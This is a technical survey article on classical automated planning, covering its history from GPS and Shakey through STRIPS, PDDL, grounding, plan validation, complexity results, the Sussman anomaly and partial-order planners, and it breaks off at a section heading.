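# Automated planning: classical models, their extensions to time and uncertainty, and their limits for real-world agents

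## What automated planning is and how it began

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with computing a course of action from an explicit description of the present state of the world, the available actions and a goal. A program that does this is called a planner. The field began in the late 1950s with programs for solving logic exercises and puzzles. It took much of its present form between 1966 and 1972, when a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California tried to use a planner to control a real robot.

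A small delivery job illustrates the parts of a planning problem. A robot is in a mail room, next to a parcel that belongs in an office. A corridor connects the two rooms, and the office door is closed. The robot needs its only gripper both to carry the parcel and to turn the door handle. If it picks up the parcel and goes straight to the office, it can't open the door because its gripper is full.

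A planner works this out in a model before the robot acts. A *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, here a set of facts such as "the parcel is in the mail room" and "the door is closed". An *action* has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Opening the door requires the robot to be in the corridor with an empty gripper, and afterwards the door is open. The *goal* is that the parcel is in the office. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the first state to one where the goal holds. The two shortest plans for this job have seven actions each. In one, the robot opens the door and then goes back for the parcel. In the other, it takes the parcel along, sets it down in the corridor, opens the door and picks the parcel up again.

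Finding either plan takes *search*. The planner tries actions in the model, computes the state each would produce, and continues from those states until one satisfies the goal. With one parcel this is easy, since the model has only 24 states: three places for the robot, four for the parcel (counting the gripper) and two positions of the door. With ten parcels, the model has just over 1.5 million states.

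Planning in this sense decides what to do, while scheduling decides when to do it and assigns shared resources. Given a set of deliveries, for example, a scheduler sets their times and allocates the one battery charger that three robots need before noon. Execution is carrying out the actions, during which a robot's wheels may slip or someone may close a door again. The distinctions are less clear in practice, because a planner that reasons about how long actions take is already doing some scheduling. Nilsson (1969), in *A Mobile Automaton*, explained "planning" as the robot system's analysis of the task before the robot begins to act.

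### Means and ends

The first planner-like program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), worked on logic. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed it in 1957, and Newell and Simon presented it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). They built it in the hope that one program could handle many kinds of task. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents a version whose core took up 4,700 words of computer memory and contained nothing about any particular subject. Symbolic logic took up another 2,100 words, and a river-crossing puzzle about missionaries and cannibals took 900.

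The core used a method that Newell and Simon named means-ends analysis. It compared the current expression with the required one, picked out a difference, and looked in a table for an operator (an action, in the vocabulary of planning) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator did not yet apply, making it applicable became a new goal, to which the core applied the same procedure. One of Newell's examples is to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order and one connective is wrong, which require different operators to fix. For the delivery robot, the first difference would be the parcel's location. Carrying the parcel into the office removes that difference but requires an open door, so opening the door becomes a subgoal.

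The search procedure was general, but much of its guidance came from the programmer, who had to write a new table, ranking of differences and set of comparison routines for each subject.

### Plans as proofs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted to express knowledge as sentences of formal logic, from which a general reasoning program could deduce what to do. He first presented such a program, the Advice Taker, at a symposium in 1958. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) contains the mature version of the notation, the situation calculus.

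In the situation calculus, a *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the calculus only expresses facts about situations, using *fluents*, which are functions of a situation. For example, at(p, x, s) is true if person p is at place x in situation s. Another function, result(p, a, s), is the situation that results when p performs action a in s. With these functions, one can write a law of action as an ordinary logical sentence, such as: if, in s, a person has a key that fits a safe and is at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key.

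Cordell Green at SRI turned this into a working planner. His program QA3 used resolution, a mechanical proof method that adds the denial of a statement to the known facts and derives a contradiction. Green, in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, begins with an object that a robot can push from b to c and from c to d:

```
A1.  AT(object1, b, s1)
A2.  for all s:  AT(object1, b, s)  implies
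                 AT(object1, c, push(object1, b, c, s))
A3.  for all s:  AT(object1, c, s)  implies
                 AT(object1, d, push(object1, c, d, s))
```

The term push(object1, b, c, s) names the state that results from the push. The user then asks the program to prove that a state exists in which the object is at d. QA3 starts from the denial, "object1 is not at d in s, or else s is an answer". Combining this with A3 gives "object1 is not at c in s, or else push(object1, c, d, s) is an answer". Combining that with A2 moves the requirement back to b, and A1 contradicts what remains. What is left is the answer the proof has been assembling along the way:

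```
s = push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1))
```

Read from the inside outwards, this is a plan to push from b to c, then from c to d. Green used the same technique for a monkey that must move a box, climb it and reach some bananas, for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and for writing small computer programs. For each, he had to write only axioms, not a problem-solving method. Shanahan (1997), in *Event Calculus Planning Revisited*, still saw this small gap between the logical specification and the running program as the approach's great attraction.

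### The frame problem

The axioms above describe only what a push changes, so the prover can't conclude anything else from them. Suppose the delivery robot's model contains the fact that the parcel is in the mail room in the first situation. When the robot drives into the corridor, the result is a new situation, and no axiom specifies where the parcel is in it. To conclude that the parcel is still in the mail room, the prover needs another axiom stating that driving does not move parcels lying on the floor.

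McCarthy and Hayes ran into this when they tried to prove that a man could reach his friend by telephone. They could not complete the proof until they added the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They named the difficulty the frame problem and noted that with *n* actions and *m* fluents (facts that can change), one might have to write *mn* such statements. A model with 100 facts and 20 actions needs up to 2,000. If each action changes three facts, 60 statements describe changes and the other 1,940 describe facts that stay the same.

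A well-chosen axiom can cover many cases, so fewer axioms have to be written. *Research and Applications* (Raphael, 1970) gives one stating that every object except the robot stays in place when the robot moves. Such an axiom saves much less work in the proof, because the prover still has to apply it to each object it needs to know about, in every state along a possible plan. Carrying 100 facts through four actions takes close to 400 small deductions that don't help choose an action, and the prover repeats them for each alternative it explores.

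A planner could instead store a full list of facts for every state and edit the list after each action, but this takes far more memory. Raphael did the calculation for what he considered a simple robot, with 1,000 facts, six plausible actions at each point and tasks of four steps. The search produces about 1,000 states, which means storing a million facts. SRI's new computer had fewer than 200,000 words of main memory at the time. Storing only the changes, about three per action, would fit.

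McCarthy and Hayes had suggested a similar approach, which was to declare which fluents an action changes and assume that the rest stay the same. But this assumption fails for facts that depend on other facts. In Raphael's example, box B2 sits on box B1, and the model includes the derived fact that B2 is at position B. If the robot pushes B1 to C, the derived fact becomes false, although the description of pushing B1 contains nothing about B2. Whoever writes the model therefore has to decide which facts are basic and which the program should recompute.

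### Shakey

These questions were pressing at SRI because Green's program was meant to control a robot. The project began with a January 1965 proposal for automata that could do reconnaissance. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Charles Rosen, who drove the project, mainly wanted a test bed for combining the separate parts of artificial intelligence. Research ran from 1966 to 1972, and the robot was nicknamed Shakey.

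Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels. Two stepping motors drove a wheel on either side, and one step moved the vehicle 1/32 of an inch. On top sat a television camera and an optical range-finder, and touch sensors called cat-whiskers stuck out around the edge. The robot pushed objects to move them; it had no arm because the team wanted to work on programs rather than mechanics. Its computer, an SDS-940 with roughly 200 kilobytes of main memory, was too big to fit on board. One radio link carried commands and sensor readings between the robot and the computer, and another carried television pictures.

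The team simplified the robot's surroundings to suit it. They built large boxes and wedges with flat, unmarked faces and lit the rooms to remove most shadows. The objects were at first partly black for contrast, but the range-finder needed reflected light, so the team replaced the black with a red that was dark enough for the camera and reflected enough light for the range-finder. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the team's own judgement that its first step towards machine vision was "very small indeed".

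In the first complete system, finished in 1969, QA3 planned only the top level of a task. Ordinary FORTRAN routines did the rest, including finding a route around obstacles on a grid map. In one task Nilsson describes, the system pushed three objects to the same place. To plan this, QA3 had to prove that there is a situation *s* and a place *p* such that all three objects are at *p* in *s*. Its plan left the first object where it was and pushed the other two to it. QA3 then had to prove further statements just to retrieve the position and size of each object for the pushing routine.

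The task needed a single frame axiom, that an object stays put when the robot pushes a different one. The frame problem barely arises with only one kind of action and one kind of fact. But the axiom was false in the laboratory because, as Green noted, a pushed box can knock into another. He also pointed out that the floor was uneven and that boxes slipped against the bumper, so no axiom would predict exactly where a box came to rest. He proposed a loop in which the robot pushes the box, backs up, looks, compares the box's position with the intended one, and plans again from there. He argued that a robot that checks its results can work with simpler and less accurate axioms, and that simpler axioms give shorter proofs.

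The method broke down with more facts and actions. Raphael's report for 1970 calls planning by QA3 "extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations" and mostly blames the frame problem. QA3 also failed to distinguish between planning actions and carrying them out. *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (Raphael, 1970) reports that the program's efficiency was very sensitive to how the user had encoded the problem in logic. This undercuts the main promise of the approach, since a user who must phrase the axioms to suit the prover is again supplying guidance by hand, much as with GPS.

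The replacement was a planner called STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) kept the theorem prover but used it only to answer questions about one state at a time, such as whether an action was applicable there. The planner chose actions by means-ends analysis, a method borrowed from GPS. Each action listed the facts it added and deleted, and the program left all other facts unchanged, so the logic no longer needed frame axioms.

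SRI kept the vehicle but rebuilt nearly everything else around STRIPS. A PDP-10 computer with more than four times the memory replaced the SDS-940. The new software had five levels, from motor commands at the bottom to an executive called PLANEX at the top, which carried out the plan and monitored its progress. The levels between included prepared routines, such as pushing a box or going through a doorway, and, above them, STRIPS. In *Research and Applications*, the project's report for 1971, Raphael, Duda and colleagues describe a world of seven rooms and three boxes. They considered its model, which held 170 axioms, quite large compared with those of any earlier automatic problem solver.

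In one planned experiment, an operator would type an English command to block the door between the clock room and the computer room with box 2. The task takes five actions: go to a door, pass through it into a middle room, go to a second door, pass through it into the clock room, and push the box in front of the door to be blocked. Each action was a packaged routine with its own error correction, so the planner never had to reason about wheel turns or camera angles. In the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues, team member Peter Hart described a "chasm" between a planner that only has to print a plan and one whose plan a physical robot must carry out. He credited PLANEX and the error-correcting routines with helping Shakey cross it. The project ended when its military sponsor moved its funding from robotics to knowledge-based systems and speech understanding.

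Fikes and Nilsson published STRIPS in 1971, and planners that leave the order of some actions open followed in the mid-1970s. In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman recast planning as a logical satisfiability problem, and in 1995 Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced the planning graph. The first international planning competition, in 1998, introduced PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is still the standard notation for planning problems. In May 1999 a planner on board NASA's Deep Space 1 probe helped control the spacecraft for parts of a few days. Around 2000, planners guided by automatically computed estimates of the remaining distance to the goal took the lead in the competitions. Researchers began testing large language models on classical planning problems in 2022 and were still comparing them with dedicated planners in 2026.

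## How a classical planning problem is written, and how hard it is

STRIPS has lasted mainly as a notation. Later planners use neither its theorem prover nor its search method, but most still describe an action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. A puzzle with three blocks illustrates the notation. Block C sits on block A, and blocks A and B sit on a table. A robot hand that can hold one block at a time has to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

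### The STRIPS representation

In its modern form, a STRIPS problem has four parts:

- *F* is a finite set of facts, such as "C is on A".
- *A* is a finite set of actions. Each action *a* has three sets of facts, namely its preconditions pre(*a*), its add effects add(*a*) and its delete effects del(*a*). It also has a cost of zero or more.
- *I* is the initial state, the set of facts that are true at the start.
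- *G* is the goal, a set of facts that must all be true at the end.

A state is a subset of *F*. The facts in it are true and all others are false. Two rules determine what an action does in a state *s*:

```
a is applicable in s  if  pre(a) ⊆ s
the next state is     s' = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
```

An action is applicable if the state contains all its preconditions. To get the next state, the planner removes the action's delete effects from the current state, then inserts its add effects. Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, still use exactly these rules, more than half a century after STRIPS.

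A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from *I* to a state containing all of *G*, where each action is applicable in the state reached by the actions before it. Its cost is the sum of the action costs. Satisficing planning accepts any plan, while optimal planning requires one of least cost. If every action costs one, as in the experiments in *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), an optimal plan is a shortest one.

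The order of deleting and adding matters when a fact is on both lists. Suppose a model mistakenly allows the delivery robot to drive from the office to the office. The action deletes "the robot is in the office" and then adds it again, so the robot stays where it is. If the action added the fact before deleting it, the resulting state would give no location for the robot.

The version that Nilsson and Fikes published in 1971 allowed a state to contain any formula of first-order logic, including general rules such as "an object in one place is not in a different place". A theorem prover checked the preconditions, which took between 73 and 85 per cent of the running time on their three test tasks. With plain sets of facts, the planner only has to look the preconditions up.

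### Three blocks, six actions

The usual encoding of the blocks puzzle has four kinds of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
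| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

"Clear" means that a block has nothing on it and is not in the hand. For three blocks there are 16 facts: six of the form "x is on y", three each for "on table", "clear" and "holding", and one for the empty hand. There are 18 actions: three for picking up a block, three for putting one down, six for stacking one block on another, and six for unstacking. The 16 facts have 65,536 subsets, but only 22 are states the robot can reach. The hand is empty in 13 of these states and holds a block in the other nine.

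The first action has to be unstacking C from A or picking up B, because nothing else is applicable. Unstacking C deletes "C on A", "C clear" and "hand empty", and adds "holding C" and "A clear". The complete plan runs as follows:

| Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | C on A; A and B on table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| unstack C from A | A and B on table; A and B clear; holding C |
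| put down C | A, B and C on table; A, B and C clear; hand empty |
| pick up B | A and C on table; A and C clear; holding B |
| stack B on C | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| pick up A | B on C; C on table; B clear; holding A |
| stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

No plan is shorter, because A and B both have to move, C has to move to free A, and each move takes one action to lift the block and another to set it down. The puzzle, known as the Sussman anomaly, is famous because a planner that finishes one goal fact before starting on the other has to undo its own work.

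The example also shows how much writing STRIPS avoids by not using frame axioms. With 16 facts and 18 actions, there are 288 action-fact pairs, and the actions list a change for only 84 of them. In the other 204, the fact stays as it was.

This sidesteps the frame problem more than it solves it, because whoever writes the model still has to keep derived facts up to date. "A is clear" follows from where the other blocks are, yet every action that covers or uncovers a block has to add or delete it. Nilsson and Fikes used a scheme that took less work, storing each derived fact with the basic facts behind it. Before using a derived fact, the program checked that those basic facts were still in the model. STRIPS could then find a four-action plan for gathering three boxes in one place, a version of the task that Green's program had failed to solve.

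### What classical planning assumes

The set notation works only because the model leaves out a good deal. Classical planning rests on seven assumptions, and everyday cases violate each of them:

- The world is finite, with a fixed stock of objects and facts. A battery's charge can take any value within a range, so no finite list of facts captures it exactly.
- The planner knows the whole state. A robot in the mail room may not know whether the office door is closed.
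- Each action has one predictable outcome. A gripper that drops one block in twenty does not fit.
- Nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In a real office, someone else may close the door.
- Actions are instantaneous. Driving down a corridor takes time, and the robot may need the corridor to stay free throughout.
- The agent performs one action at a time. Two robots lifting a heavy table have to act together.
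- The goal is fixed in advance, and a plan either achieves it or does not. A manager may want as many parcels as possible by noon, urgent ones first, and then change the order at eleven.

In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe several of these limits, which they encountered while working on space operations. The charge of a spacecraft's battery followed a system of differential equations, and the plan had to keep the charge above a critical level at every moment. They also note that people's goals can be "technical, political, ambiguous, prioritized, secretive or changeable", and that no planning language can express some of them.

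### Writing it down in PDDL

PDDL divides a problem between two files. The domain file contains what all problems of one kind share: the types of object, the predicates (templates for facts) and the action schemas (templates for actions). In the blocks domain, one schema covers all six ways of unstacking:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters   (?x ?y - block)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
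  :effect       (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
                     (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
                     (not (hand-empty))))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, and "not" in an effect marks a deletion. The problem file supplies the objects, the initial state and the goal:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects A B C - block)
  (:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
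         (clear B) (clear C) (hand-empty))
  (:goal (and (on A B) (on B C))))
```

A puzzle with fifty blocks needs a new problem file but no change to the domain file. PDDL does not check that the initial state makes sense. Pereira and colleagues point out that a syntactically valid file can still put two blocks directly on top of the same block. Their planner checks such properties before it searches, and it found an error in a competition problem whose initial state placed a robot on a tile also listed as clear.

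The core of PDDL is STRIPS, but the language also offers an extension based on ADL, the Action Description Language, which Edwin Pednault proposed in 1987. ADL allows preconditions with "or", "not" and "for all", as well as conditional effects, which occur only if some further condition holds when the agent acts. For example, *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) analyses a competition domain in which stopping a lift at a floor makes every passenger with that destination leave and everyone waiting there board. A single ADL action can describe this, but an action with a fixed add list and delete list cannot, because the changes depend on the state.

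To express the same thing in STRIPS, a modeler could write a separate stop action for each combination of passengers affected, which means up to 1,024 actions for ten passengers. The modeler could instead write a chain of small actions that handle one passenger at a time, which keeps the model small but makes the plans longer.

### Grounding

Most planners begin by grounding the problem, which means substituting objects for the variables in every schema. This turns the PDDL files into a plain STRIPS problem. For the three blocks, blind substitution gives 24 actions, including six useless ones such as stacking A on itself. The planner of Pereira and colleagues removes such actions by finding pairs of facts that can never be true together. Stacking A on itself would require A to be both clear and in the hand. The planner also skips any action with a precondition that is false at the start and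 that no action can change, and drops actions that can't influence the goal.

With *n* blocks, this encoding has (*n* + 1)² facts and 2*n*² actions, so 100 blocks give 10,201 facts and 20,000 actions. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) uses an encoding without the hand, in which a single action moves a block from one place to another. With three blocks, this encoding has 12 facts and also 18 actions, and the shortest plan has only three steps. But each action now involves three blocks or places instead of two, so 100 blocks give 990,000 actions.

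A schema with *k* variables and *n* candidate objects for each has up to *n*^*k* ground versions, so six variables and 100 objects give up to a trillion. Lifted planners avoid this by working with the schemas directly and filling in objects only when needed. Predicates usually have fewer variables than actions, and therefore fewer ground versions, so Filipe and Behnke's planner grounds part of the state description but leaves the actions as schemas. It outperformed LiSAT, the leading lifted planner for finding shortest plans, in five of nine domains that are hard to ground.

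### Checking a plan

A plan is much easier to check than to find. A validator starts from the initial state, tests the preconditions of each action and applies its effects before moving to the next, then tests the goal. If someone leaves "put down C" out of the six-step plan, the check fails at "pick up B" because the hand is not empty.

Howey and colleagues built VAL, the standard validator for PDDL, to check the several thousand plans that entrants produced in the third international planning competition. VAL also helped to settle what PDDL means. They observed that few people read a language's formal definition in detail, and that a proof that a planner is correct only covers its developers' reading of the rules. Testing every planner's output with the same program exposes differences between these readings. People who write plans by hand can also use VAL, since it reports why a plan fails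 and suggests repairs.

VAL checks a plan against the model, so it can't detect that the model is wrong. Such mistakes are easy to make. Haslum and Corrêa (2024) spell out all 16 facts and 18 actions of the three-block problem in *The Universal PDDL Domain*. Their initial state omits the fact that the hand is empty, so no action is possible. Their unstack actions also fail to delete that fact. If this were the only error, a validator would accept a plan in which the robot picks up B while still holding C. Competition domains have contained similar errors. Helmert (2006) found in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* that the PDDL version of a domain about pumping oil products through pipelines sometimes allowed planners to overfill a storage area, which made some unsolvable problems solvable.

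### How hard planning is in the worst case

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input (as its square, for example), no matter how long the program takes. It is PSPACE-complete if, in addition, every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it at least as hard as any of them.

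Deciding whether a plan exists takes little memory because a program can do it without storing the plan. With *n* facts there are at most 2^*n* states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2^*n* actions. To check whether such a plan connects two states, the program tries every state as a possible halfway point. For each candidate, it checks the two halves in the same way, and keeps halving until it reaches single actions. This takes only *n* levels of halving, and the program stores only a few states per level. For 100 facts, a few hundred states of 100 bits each are enough, but the running time is astronomical.

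Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE by translating Turing machines into planning problems. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the planning problem, some facts record the symbol in each cell of the tape, and others record the machine's position and internal state. Each step of the machine becomes a few actions. The goal is for the machine to accept its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. If the machine uses only a polynomial amount of tape, the planning problem has polynomially many facts and actions.

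So no algorithm solves every STRIPS problem in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE, which few computer scientists believe. Helmert and Röger (2025) add in *Planning and Optimization* that, unless NP = PSPACE, planning can't be translated efficiently into any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. They also show that deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case optimal planning is no harder than finding any plan.

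Checking a plan takes time proportional to its length, but even a shortest plan can be exponentially long, so quick checking doesn't put planning in NP. Consider a binary counter with one action for each digit. The action turns that digit from 0 to 1 and resets all the lower digits to 0, and it is applicable only when the lower digits are all 1. Counting from 000 to 111 takes seven steps. With 20 digits it takes 1,048,575 steps, although the model has only 20 actions and at most one is applicable at a time. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks needs the same number of moves, since *d* disks take 2^*d* − 1. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) notes this in arguing that fast general strategies can't solve the puzzle.

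Planning can remain PSPACE-complete even when actions are tightly restricted. Bylander showed this for actions with at most two preconditions and two effects, and later work extended the result to two preconditions and one effect. The exact complexity is unknown for one precondition and one effect. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) looked for exponentially long shortest plans in this case. After two weeks of computing, they had proved that with six facts, and therefore 64 states, no shortest plan has more than 39 actions. It is still unknown whether the maximum grows exponentially as facts are added.

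Planning becomes harder without the classical assumptions. In the results that Helmert and Röger collect, planning with uncertain outcomes takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the agent always sees what happened. If the agent sees only part of the state, this rises to doubly exponential time. With numerical variables, most versions of the problem are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly for every input.

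### Why benchmark problems are often much easier

Bylander considered the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". But they concern the hardest problems that the notation can express, such as simulating a Turing machine, and people rarely need to solve those. In the blocks world, a planner can always reach the goal by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

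Helmert worked out the difficulty of the competition domains one by one, in his 2001 paper on transport and the 2006 paper on later benchmarks. "Easy" here means solvable in polynomial time:

| Difficulty | Examples |
|---|---|
| Even a shortest plan is easy to find | Gripper (carrying balls between rooms), PSR (restoring a power network) |
| Some plan is easy, a shortest one is NP-hard | Logistics (trucks and aircraft), Rovers, Satellite |
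| Finding any plan is NP-hard | Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel), Pipesworld (oil pipelines), FreeCell (a card game) |
| Finding any plan is PSPACE-complete | Airport (ground traffic) |

The transport domains show what makes planning hard. If fuel is unlimited, a planner can deliver the parcels one at a time, and it only has to check that a vehicle can reach each parcel and then its destination. Finding a shortest plan is harder because the deliveries have to be combined into one efficient route, a problem closely related to the travelling salesman problem. When fuel is limited, even an inefficient plan is hard to find. If vehicles can leave each place only once, the planner may need a route that visits every place exactly once, and finding one is a classic NP-complete problem. In the airport domain, space is limited, and aircraft block one another's taxiways like pieces in a sliding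 puzzle. Helmert proved that the shortest plans for some of these problems are exponentially long.

An easy domain can still be hard for a general planner. PSR has a short recipe for optimal plans: open all the switches next to the faulty lines, then close others as long as each one brings power to a new line. Yet Helmert reported that PSR was very challenging for the best planners of the time, which were given the actions and the goal but not the recipe. Splitting a task into domain and problem files also doesn't guarantee that such a recipe exists. Haslum and Corrêa wrote a PDDL domain with a single action schema whose problem files can encode any ground planning problem, so a strategy for that domain would amount to a general planner.

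One attempt to explain what the easy domains have in common is a measure called width, which is roughly the number of facts a search has to track together. If a problem has width *k*, a planner can search outwards from the initial state, keep only the new states that make some combination of at most *k* facts true for the first time, and still find a shortest plan. According to *On Policy Reuse* (2024), this takes time proportional to at most *N*^(2*k*−1) for *N* facts, which is polynomial for any fixed *k*. With 100 blocks and a width of one, the search would keep at most about 10,000 of the more than 10^150 possible states.

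*Combined Task and Motion Planning Via Sketch Decompositions* (2024) reports that a width of one or two is enough in many benchmark domains when the goal is a single fact. Goals with several facts often split into a series of such problems, although the order can matter, as in the three-block example. Measuring the width in advance is also hard. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether one version of width stays within a given limit is PSPACE-complete. A planner can instead try a width of one, then two, and so on until it finds a plan.

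## Working from subgoals: goal stacks, partial orders and task hierarchies

A robot can start by picking up any of a hundred blocks spread over a table, but most of these first moves don't help it reach its goal. Early planners avoided trying them all by working from the goal, as GPS had done with means-ends analysis.

### The STRIPS procedure

Nilsson and Fikes rejected a plain forward search because they expected robots to have so many actions available that the tree of states would become unmanageable. STRIPS instead kept a list of goals with each state and always worked on the one at the front:

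1. Try to prove the front goal from the current state.
2. If the proof fails, treat the unfinished proof as the difference between the state and the goal. Find an action whose add effects would let the proof continue, and put its preconditions at the front of the list.
3. If the proof succeeds and the goal was the precondition of a waiting action, apply that action to the state and remove the goal from the list.
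4. Repeat until the original goal holds.

When states are plain sets of facts, the difference is the goal facts missing from the state. The list is a stack, so the program deals first with whatever it added last. Several actions could often supply a missing fact, so STRIPS kept the alternatives in a search tree and chose which branch to extend partly by how many goals remained on its list.

This kept the search narrow. In one test, the robot had to turn on a light switch too high to reach. STRIPS generated only 21 nodes, 13 of which lay on the path to its solution. In the resulting plan, however, the robot needlessly climbs onto a box and off again before pushing the box to the switch.

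The procedure also chooses actions by the facts they add and ignores the facts they delete, as Fikes and Nilsson (1993) pointed out in *STRIPS, a retrospective*. An action that supplies one fact may therefore delete another that the plan still needs.

### The Sussman anomaly

The three-block puzzle, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the planner starts with "A on B". Stacking A on B requires holding A, and picking up A requires A to be clear. Unstacking C from A clears it, but fills the hand, so the robot has to put C down before it can pick up A. After four actions A is on B, and the planner turns to "B on C":

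| Goal | Actions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | A on B; B and C on table |
| B on C | unstack A from B, put down A, pick up B, stack B on C | B on C; A and C on table |
| A on B, again | pick up A, stack A on B | A on B; B on C |

The plan takes ten actions instead of six. Starting with "B on C" is worse and takes 14. The robot puts B on C, which is still on top of A, then has to take both off to reach A. By the time A is on B, B is back on the table. Tate notes in *A Review of Knowledge-Based Planning Techniques* that a planner that ignores such interactions can produce redundant steps or, at worst, achieve the same goals over and over without end.

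The puzzle proves that a planner can't always achieve goals one after another, even if it can choose the order. The problem is still easy to solve, since a blind search through its 22 states finds the six-action plan at once. The trouble with achieving goals in sequence also depends on how the user writes the goal. If the goal included "C on table", a planner could achieve that first, then "B on C", then "A on B", without undoing anything.

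A planner can solve the puzzle while still working on fully ordered plans, as long as it interleaves the work on different goals. In the four actions for "A on B" above, the robot should put B on C after it puts C down and before it picks up A. Several planners of the mid-1970s made such repairs. Tate describes one, WARPLAN, that moved an interfering action earlier in the plan until the action did no harm. Richard Waldinger's planner moved the goal itself to an earlier point, and so avoided adding an action if the goal already held there.

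### Leaving the order open

Earl Sacerdoti, a member of the Shakey team, observed that although people carry out plans one step at a time, a plan doesn't have to be a sequence. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975), he represented a plan as a partial ordering, in which some steps must precede others and the rest remain unordered. Sacerdoti's planner NOAH was part of a system for guiding an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor (Tate, 1976).

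NOAH added an ordering only when two steps interfered, but it kept no alternatives, so it could never undo a bad choice. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) reported that this left NOAH unable to solve even some simple block problems. Tate's own planner, NONLIN, could return to earlier choices and change them, and it also recorded why each step was in the plan. In a house-building plan, for example, an entry might record that step 4 erects the scaffolding that must be standing at step 6. NONLIN then had to protect the scaffolding only between those two steps, whereas NOAH also protected side effects that nothing later in the plan needed.

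Later planners call such a record a *causal link*. It consists of a step that supplies a fact, a step that needs it, and the fact itself. A partial-order planner builds a plan out of steps, orderings and causal links. It begins with two dummy steps, Start, whose effects are the facts of the initial state, and Finish, whose preconditions are the goal. It then repeats the following:

1. Pick an *open condition*, a precondition that no causal link supports yet.
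2. Choose a step that adds this fact, either one already in the plan or a new one. Order it before the step that needs the fact, and record the causal link. The preconditions of a new step become open conditions.
3. Look for *threats*. A step threatens a causal link if it deletes the linked fact and could still fall between the two linked steps.
4. Remove each threat by ordering the threatening step before the supplier or after the consumer. If neither is possible, go back and make a different choice.

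The plan is finished when it has no open conditions and no threats. Any sequence that respects the remaining orderings will then work.

The three blocks are easiest to follow in the encoding without a hand. Moving B onto C requires both blocks to be clear, and afterwards C is no longer clear. One possible run goes like this:

| Open condition | Supplied by | Threat | New ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
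| B on C (for Finish) | new step: move B to C | none | none |
| B clear (for moving B) | Start | none yet | none |
| A on B (for Finish) | new step: move A to B | covers B, which must be clear when B moves | move B before A |
| A clear (for moving A) | new step: move C to table | none | move C before A |
| C clear (for moving C) | Start | moving B covers C | move C before B |

Start supplies the other preconditions, such as "A on table". In both threats, the harmful step can't go before Start, so the planner has to place it after the step that needs the fact. The orderings allow only one sequence, which moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The planner worked on "B on C" first, which would lead a STRIPS-style planner to use eight extra actions. Here it added none, because the order in which the planner works on goals doesn't determine the order in which the plan achieves them.

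Ten years after NOAH, nobody had established exactly when such programs work. David Chapman set out to copy NOAH for another project. He recounts in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) that after four readings and three misconceived attempts he had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". He rebuilt the method as a short algorithm, TWEAK, and proved that it returns only correct plans and finds one whenever one exists.

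TWEAK relies on a fast test of whether a fact is certain to hold at a given point in a plan whose order is still open. Chapman found that the test works for plain add and delete lists, but that the question becomes NP-hard with conditional effects. UCPOP, which Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld published in 1992, handles conditional effects without answering that question. It only checks that every precondition has a causal link and that nothing threatens that link. It can also remove a threat by making sure that the condition for a harmful effect is false when the step takes place.

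### Was it faster?

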